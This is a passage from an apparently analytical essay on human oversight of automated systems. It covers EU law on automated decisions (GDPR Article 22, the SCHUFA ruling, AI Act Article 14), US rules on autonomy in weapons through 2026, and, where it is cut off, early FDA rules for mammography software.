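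That argument is strongest when the operator has to verify the computer's reasoning, and weaker when the operator has other information or needs only to see that something has plainly gone wrong. But automation can hide a growing fault, because a control system that keeps correcting for it may hold the readings steady until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

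Her remedies had drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Computers could make decisions slowly enough for people to follow, even if that was less efficient. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds, such as those in certain nuclear reactors. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The systems that failed least often might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

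Bainbridge also called monitoring one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

She still expected people to remain, because automating some tasks would cost more than it was worth and the public would not accept high-risk systems "with no human component". The second reason would hold even if the human component did nothing to make the plant safer.

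### The case against fixed lists

Bainbridge thought it was no longer enough to assign people and machines the tasks each did best, because doing so ignored how they would work together and how operators would keep their skills. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. They argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses that could be listed. When an autopilot takes over routine flying, for example, the pilot's work changes from flying to programming and watching, and the pilot may become worse at flying by hand.

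Tests of people working unaided are therefore a poor guide to how well they will supervise a machine. A doctor who reads scans better than a program may lose that advantage after years of approving its answers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a related problem. Engineers use training, procedures and automation to control variation in how people work, but these measures seldom succeed unless people can adapt them to the circumstances.

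De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report had anticipated much of this. Besides warning about monitoring, the report noted that a pilot who relied too much on automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. They also object that advice to make people and machines good partners doesn't settle whether an engineer should automate a particular task. That objection is fair, since somebody still has to decide, but it doesn't justify applying the method literally, because the method compares people and machines as they are before the automation is introduced.

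## 1978 to 2026: the right to a human decision in European law

Engineers who followed Fitts's list gave a task to people only if people did it better than machines. European legislators who wrote the first rules on automated decisions had other reasons for wanting a person to decide, and some openly accepted that the person might be wrong.

### The French law of 1978

In the 1970s the French public learned from a news report that the government planned to link its records on every citizen through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to the data protection law of 1978, whose Article 2 is the origin of Europe's later rules on automated decisions.

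Article 2 covered decisions that involved assessing human behaviour, and it contained no exceptions. Public authorities and private companies could not base such a decision solely on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Judges could not base a decision on such a profile at all, even alongside other evidence. Article 3 gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

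*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the successive drafts. The government's 1976 version applied only to courts and public authorities, and would have let a judge rely partly on a computer's assessment. Parliament extended the rule to private companies and made it stricter for judges, but limited it to profiling.

A 1977 report by a French Senate committee gives some of the reasons. According to Djeffal, the senators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They acknowledged that human decisions could be "fallible", but they worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. These arguments are about dignity and accountability. The senators could hardly have compared the accuracy of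 people and machines, because most of the systems they feared did not yet exist in France.

### The Commission's reasons in 1990 and 1992

In September 1990 the European Commission proposed a similar right for the whole European Community. Its explanatory memorandum presented a human decision as something owed to the person. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes a passage in which the Commission wrote that it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. If a powerful institution decided solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow", that person would have no way to influence the outcome.

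This argument holds even if the profile is perfectly accurate. But it supports a right to be heard more directly than a right to a human judge. A machine might satisfy the right to be heard if it could take an applicant's objections into account.

The European Commission gave a different reason in the memorandum to its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive* (1992). It warned that the results of increasingly sophisticated software have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Researchers call this automation bias, and the Commission thought it might become a major problem. It wrote that software could help with a decision, but that "human judgment must have its place".

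In the memorandum's examples, an employer would break the rule by rejecting a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test, or by ranking applicants solely on a personality test. A cash machine that refuses money to a customer over the credit limit would not break it, because the machine applies no personality profile.

Neither passage argues that people judge more accurately than computers. The 1992 passage comes closer by warning that people may give a computer's result too much weight, but that result can still be better than their own judgment.

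The Commission's lending example is further evidence that accuracy was not the main aim. A bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by waiting until staff had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. A reviewer who sees only refusals can reverse the wrongful refusal of a good borrower but cannot stop a loan to a bad one. A bank that used people to improve its accuracy would want them to check the approvals too.

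In 1992 the Commission feared that people would defer to computers, yet its remedy was to require a person, who might also defer. It wrote that the share of human judgment should rise with the danger to the individual, but the article it drafted set no such scale.

The Commission also rejected the European Parliament's suggestion that consent should be enough to permit an automated decision. It wrote that a job-seeker's consent is not a sufficient safeguard because the job-seeker and the employer are not on equal terms.

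Bygrave infers from the Commission's remarks that it also saw judging people by their data as a threat to human dignity. The inference is plausible given the French senators' fears.

### The 1995 Directive

The rule became European Union law in *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), usually called the Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required each member state to write into national law a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects on people or significantly affected them, and that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

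There were two main exceptions. A company could make automated decisions when making or carrying out a contract, provided that it granted the person's request or offered suitable safeguards, such as a chance to give their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it protected the person's legitimate interests.

A state could comply by letting people object to the decisions instead of banning them. In Bygrave's reading, an organisation had to review its criteria critically after a successful objection but did not have to change them.

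The word "solely" caused the most trouble. On a very strict reading, no decision is solely automated, because people write the programs. On a loose one, an organisation could escape the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produced. Bygrave argued that a decision is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official. Under that interpretation, a signature alone is not enough to escape the rule, which partly addresses the Commission's worry about deference.

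### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the Directive and binds organisations directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The text no longer requires the processing to evaluate aspects of a person, although some commentators still read that condition into it.

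The article has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

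Where an exception applies, no human has to be in the loop or on it. A lender can refuse a loan automatically, and a member of staff looks at the case only if the applicant asks.

In 2012 the Commission proposed allowing consent as an exception, which it had refused to do in 1992. Parliament's tougher 2014 text covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment with an explanation. The final version dropped "predominantly", so Article 22 may not cover a decision by a loan officer who relies heavily on a score but also uses some judgment of her own. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines under which the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

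The GDPR's preamble treats accuracy as a matter of building the system well. Under Recital 71, organisations should use appropriate statistical methods, correct the causes of inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error. The recital lists human intervention separately, among the safeguards for the person affected.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided a case about one company calculating a score and another company's staff following it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score for the probability that someone will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

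The Court disagreed in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 because a person took the final step. The bank usually could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court also settled a long dispute among commentators by treating Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

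A decision is therefore not a human one if a person merely follows a score. The Court looked at how much the loan officer influenced the outcome and did not ask whether she judged borrowers better than SCHUFA. It did not say how often she would have to depart from the score, or for what reasons, before the score was no longer decisive.

Meehl and his successors found that formulas usually predict at least as well as professionals, so a loan officer may follow a score closely because it is the best guide she has. If lenders respond to the ruling by encouraging staff to depart from scores more often, those staff may make more mistakes. The ruling is easier to defend as a protection for the applicant, since SCHUFA must now either qualify for one of the exceptions and accept its safeguards or make sure that lenders don't rely so heavily on its scores.

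### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, and some products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using it, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

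Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). The overseer therefore has to deal with whatever the designers failed to fix, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

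Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor:** They should understand the system's relevant capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
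- **Remain aware of automation bias:** This matters especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
- **Interpret the output:** They should be able to read it correctly, with the help of any tools available.
- **Override:** They should be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- **Stop:** They should be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely.

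None of this requires a person to approve each output. A person on the loop can satisfy paragraph 4 if the oversight suits the risk.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face that matches a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

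Suppose two checkers each independently reject half of all false matches and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones. A match is accepted only if both confirm it, so together they reject 75% of false matches but also 9.75% of correct ones. Adding the second checker therefore reduces total mistakes only if more than about 16% of the matches are false.

That condition may well hold when a system searches a large crowd for a few people, because even a low error rate then produces many false matches. The rule can also make sense below 16% if stopping an innocent person is worse than missing a suspect. The benefit shrinks if both checkers tend to trust the same system, or if one knows what the other decided.

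EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Whether people can do what Article 14 asks

Critics object that Article 14 assumes people can oversee AI, which they may not be able to do. The researcher Ben Green, for example, surveyed oversight policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the functions those policies give them.

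The objection is weakest against the power to stop or override a system, which a provider can build and test. It is stronger against the requirement that people detect unexpected performance and interpret outputs correctly. Bainbridge's argument applies to this requirement because an overseer who cannot follow the system's reasoning cannot fully check it.

A defender of Article 14 can point to paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. A provider whose system does not meet this requirement may not lawfully put it on the EU market. On this reading, the legislators required this ability rather than assuming that people have it.

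That is a good answer in principle, but the Act does not define "effectively". Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to measure how many errors overseers catch or how many correct outputs they overturn. A provider could supply a clear screen, thorough instructions and a working stop button, and the overseers could still fail to meet the break-even condition. Technical standards might require tests with real overseers. Without such tests, the objection succeeds against Article 14 as a way of improving accuracy.

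The legislators had reasons besides accuracy for requiring human oversight. Recital 27 links it to respect for dignity and personal autonomy, and to keeping AI under appropriate human control. These aims could justify having an overseer who rarely improves a decision, but that person would still need to understand enough to use the power to intervene.

### When Article 14 takes effect

As of December 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when technical standards were ready. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

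White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, credit and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

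The amendments leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But they allow the Commission to limit how far the article applies to some regulated products where other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. The amendments also weaken a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

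The November 2025 package would also change Article 22 of the GDPR to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes after the AI amendments had taken effect.

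## 1988 to 2026: US military rules on autonomy in weapons

European legislators required a human decision mainly for the sake of the person it affects. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons have the narrower aim of preventing attacks on targets the commander did not intend to hit. Both people and machines have caused such mistakes, and the two best-known American cases support different conclusions about which to rely on.

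### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles to them. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner on the captain's order, killing all 290 people on board.

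Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending and transmitting a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, because men who expected an attack interpreted the evidence to match that expectation. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small screen and call it out.

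In the 2003 Iraq war, two friendly-fire incidents began with classification errors by the US Army's Patriot system, which defends an area against aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working either. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. US Central Command found that Patriot had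 also mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot radars may have detected friendly aircraft millions of times. If Patriot misclassified one in 100,000 of these detections, a million detections would produce ten false alarms. A crew that looked only at the alarms would then see more false ones than real ones. The board found that Patriot's operating method, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, was largely automatic. It recommended "more operator involvement and control".

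That remedy would not have saved Flight 655, because the captain of the Vincennes already had control. His crew overrode correct data, while the Patriot crews failed to correct wrong classifications. Training crews to trust the machine more would have made errors like the Vincennes crew's less likely, but errors like the Patriot crews' more likely.

### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive mentions neither accident. It assigns responsibilities and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not intend to target. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the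 commander's intent allow.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its operator is therefore in the loop, whereas someone supervising an autonomous weapon is at most on the loop.

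A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank them, bring them to the operator's attention and choose when to fire, provided that a person decides which ones to attack. The weapon meets this definition even if the operator always accepts the first target on the list, though the operator then has little influence over what is attacked.

Homing missiles that nobody can steer after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics that make the missile's sensor likely to find only the chosen target. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

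### Senior review and its exemptions

Officials must approve some weapons twice under the 2012 directive, in addition to the Pentagon's usual procedures for buying weapons.

1. The military service developing a weapon establishes whether an exemption applies.
2. If none does, three officials review the design before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon will complete an attack in the time its commander intends, or else stop or seek the operator's input. They also check its safeguards, the plans for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review.
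3. The same officials review the weapon again before the military puts it into service. By then the tests must have assessed its performance in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must also have completed their review.
4. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except the legal review.

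The directive exempts three groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise, so long as the weapons do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

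Aegis and Patriot can both work automatically in the way the exemption for defensive weapons describes. The directive gives no reason for this exemption, but speed is the obvious one. When dozens of missiles are approaching a ship, waiting for a person to approve each shot may mean losing the ship. The exemption is compatible with a belief that people would judge better than machines if they had time, which they may not have during an attack.

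An autonomous weapon that selects and attacks people is not exempt, but it could still go into service under the directive if it passed both reviews and complied with the law of war.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase.

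The standard covers the use of force as a whole, not each target. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to spend thirty minutes searching a stretch of desert for enemy radars, knowing that no civilians live there and no friendly radars are nearby. The drone finds and destroys a radar without anyone approving that strike. The commander has still judged the place, the duration and the kind of target, and reviewers could decide that this was enough.

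The directive therefore contains no general human-in-the-loop requirement, and the phrase does not appear in it. The US government explained the standard in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, where campaigners were proposing "meaningful human control" instead. The government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning could vary between weapons, between situations and even between functions of the same weapon. It also said that a computer might perform some functions better than a person, which is close to the reasoning of Fitts's list.

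The directive's list of what can cause a weapon to fail begins with human error, followed by failures of interaction between people and machines. Malfunctions, software errors, enemy interference and unforeseen battlefield situations come later. The order may not matter, but the inclusion of human error shows that the drafters regarded the operator as a possible source of failure as well as a protection against it. The services must therefore certify that operators have been trained and review that training periodically.

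### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and kept its central standard word for word.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The same three officials at both stages | The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at both stages, with the research under secretary before development and the acquisition under secretary before fielding |
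| Defensive exemption | Defence of crewed bases and vehicles | Also covers supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions |
| Modified weapons | Retesting after changes | A new senior review if the changes go substantially beyond the earlier approval |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI |
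| Support for reviewers | None specified | A permanent working group |

A supervised weapon can now defend an uncrewed vehicle, such as an empty boat, without senior review, though it may attack only equipment. Protecting military property is evidently a sufficient reason to use the faster procedure, so the need to save lives does not fully explain the defensive exemption.

Another change makes it harder to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous. The 2023 text defines a "specific target group" as something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, and explicitly excludes a model of tank. Missiles are semi-autonomous if an operator picks out five tanks on a screen and sends the missiles after them, but a drone told to attack any tank of a certain model it finds is autonomous and needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

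The Department of Defense also removed "human" from several definitions, so that "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised". The glossary describes an operator as "a person", so this probably changed little. The department kept human error first in its list of causes of failure, but added that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The reviewers therefore have to accept some mistakes, whether people or machines make them.

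The rules no longer expressly bar waiving the legal review in cases of urgent military need. Another paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review new weapons, so the change may matter less than it seems.

### The commitment on nuclear weapons

The United States has adopted a human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear weapons, though Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A defence law of December 2024 added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

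The 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch. If software alone determined that an attack was under way and reported this as fact, the commitment would not be met, even if the president then gave the order.

This rule does not depend on officers reading radar better than computers do. As at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, nothing happens until a person acts, so confusion or a broken connection means no launch. That default makes sense where acting wrongly is far worse than acting late. For a ship under missile attack, acting late may be worse, since a late response can be as bad as none.

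Automatic retaliation would expose the country to every false alarm that a person might have caught, and Petrov's case suggests that such alarms happen. Its supporters can argue that an enemy might strike first if it expects a slow response. People can also fail to stop a mistaken attack, as on the Vincennes, where a person could have refused to fire and did not. Requiring a human decision prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but it does not ensure that the people involved are right.

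### How much the directive assumes about operators

Directive 3000.09's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the best evidence that it rests on a belief in operator superiority. Even a lethal weapon avoids senior review if a person selects its targets, as if human selection made it safe enough. Yet the crew of the Vincennes selected their own target in 1988 and shot down an airliner. The Department of Defense also required a weapon to stop or seek the operator's input if it could not complete an attack as intended. This left the operator to handle cases that the designers did not foresee, as in the industrial plants that Bainbridge studied.

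Neither provision depends on a strong form of the assumption that humans are superior. The military had decades of experience with weapons whose operators chose the targets, and could exempt them because it understood them better than weapons that chose their own. Semi-autonomous weapons must still be tested and their operators trained. When a weapon cannot do what its commander intended, asking a person also returns the decision to someone with the authority to make a new one.

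The definition of an unintended engagement is stronger evidence on the other side. Its standard is what the weapon's commanders and operators intended, not the best available choice. If an autonomous drone ignored its assigned target and destroyed a more valuable one with less risk to civilians, its choice might be better than the commander's, but the engagement would still be unintended. A rule based only on the quality of judgment would give no reason to prohibit that attack, but a rule meant to keep force under command would, because a commander cannot answer for attacks that the weapon chose against instructions.

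The directive gives even less support to designer superiority. It requires the Pentagon's testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Samuel argued that a program that works properly puts out only what people have put in, but the testers have to assume that the designers may not know everything they have put in.

In 2016, Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, described three roles for a person in a weapon system. The person can be an essential operator who does what the machine cannot, a moral agent who decides whether force is justified, or a fail-safe who steps in when something goes wrong. Only the first role requires the person to be better than the machine at the task itself. Scharre's account came four years after the directive, so it is evidence of one drafter's thinking rather than a record of why the department adopted it.

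Judging by the texts, the directive is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements and keep commanders responsible, and it relies most on operators when they select targets themselves. This leaves a weakness similar to that of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Reviewers must confirm that an operator can exercise judgment, but the directive does not expressly require anyone to measure how often operators stop or cause wrongful attacks.

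### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive lets the Pentagon decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set its own limits by seeking assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

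In its argument about weapons, Anthropic assumed that human operators are superior to AI, but only for now. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could not be counted on to show the judgment of trained troops. He acknowledged that such weapons might later prove critical to national defence. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have to reconsider its limit on such weapons as the models improve.

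The courts have instead considered whether the government could punish the company for its position. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

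### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Several of its provisions address the same conflict, though it does not name Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

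The memorandum gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and officials must review the directive every year as AI changes. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published a new version, although it could have issued one without making it public.

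The memorandum's public text does not mention human judgment, and it mentions human oversight only in a criticism of rival countries for neglecting it. Instead, the White House kept commanders and heads of agencies accountable for protecting Americans' rights and privacy when their organisations use AI, and required the systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as allowing someone to monitor them and correct them as needed. A system supervised by a person on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps a system supervised by another machine could too.

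The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with its "associated guidance". A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from critical nuclear decisions, so NSPM-11 appears to have cancelled that version of the nuclear commitment. It did not repeal the policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024.

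### The revised targeting doctrine

Three weeks after the memorandum, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, which guides commanders in choosing and attacking targets. According to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), people initiate actions under current rules, but the revised doctrine raises the possibility of AI systems initiating them under human control, and even of fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study.

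The change would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The reasons given in the summary are the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries with AI, not a finding that machines choose targets better. Wiener had argued that a machine's speed might leave a person unable to stop it in time, but in the doctrine, speed is a reason to let the machine start without waiting for a person. Both points can be true, so supervision may be weakest in the battles where the military most wants to rely on it.

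Sputnik also cites earlier press reports that American planners used the Maven Smart System, with Claude, to select targets for operations against Iran. Software of this kind may fall outside Directive 3000.09, because in 2023 the Department of Defense expressly excluded systems that are not weapon systems. If it does, a pilot could attack a target that software had found and ranked, and the aircraft and its missiles would not be autonomous weapons under the directive.

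### The Senate's draft for 2027

Congress could write the directive's standard into law. In an advocacy letter, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), ARI objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

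The draft would write the directive's standard and its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee specified what this involves:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end its operation.
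- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The people controlling the system must receive adequate data to monitor it.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

These provisions come closer to a human-on-the-loop requirement than the directive does, because every covered system would have to allow a person to supervise it. They would not require anyone to approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

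The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Pentagon classify each system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. Officials would still have to work out whether more human judgment reduces those risks, and in the case of the Vincennes, human judgment caused the harm.

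A proposed register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could show how often people prevented a wrongful attack and how often they caused one, if it recorded what operators did as well as what the machines did. But the office that would judge whether the weapons work reliably may struggle to do so. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

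Experts interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) doubted the law would be enough. One of them, Tsotniashvili, called it a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control. The ethicist Jovana Davidovic pointed out that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more its developers' decisions determine what it does. A law that makes commanders responsible may therefore leave out some of the developers whose judgment matters most.

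The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is firmer than a policy statement but narrower than the 2022 commitment, which also covered the information behind the decision. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid the military from using the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States, the other use that Anthropic had resisted.

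The committee's bill has not become law. Senate Democrats blocked it in July because of the war with Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence bill had come together well enough to pass as part of a larger package. Negotiators were still working on that package eight days before government funding was due to run out (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). It was not yet clear whether the final text would include the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

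## 1998 to 2018: medical software as an aid to the doctor

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first software for finding breast cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). The FDA required the radiologist to examine the films before seeing the computer's marks. The radiologist then decided what to do about the marks. This requirement was more specific than the Pentagon's directive, which leaves officials to decide how much a person must do before a weapon fires.

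### Why the software came second

The software was meant to help with lapses of attention. American radiologists missed 20 breast cancers for every 80 they found through routine screening, according to the FDA (1998). About half of the missed cancers looked benign, while the rest had visible signs that the radiologist had overlooked.

A second radiologist can catch some of these. At an FDA workshop on computer-aided diagnosis (FDA, 1996), Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago said that a second human reader could find up to 15% more cancers, but that only about 5% of American practices used one. He wanted a computer to act as the second reader, with the radiologist still making the final decision.

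Keeping the radiologist in charge also made it easier to argue for approval. The workshop's summary records the view that software that only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the standard for software that makes one. Stanley Lapidus of Tufts University proposed instead approving any device that discriminates better than a person. Paul Krieger, representing a chain of clinical laboratories, warned that people who used such devices to read cervical smears might become complacent and detect less.

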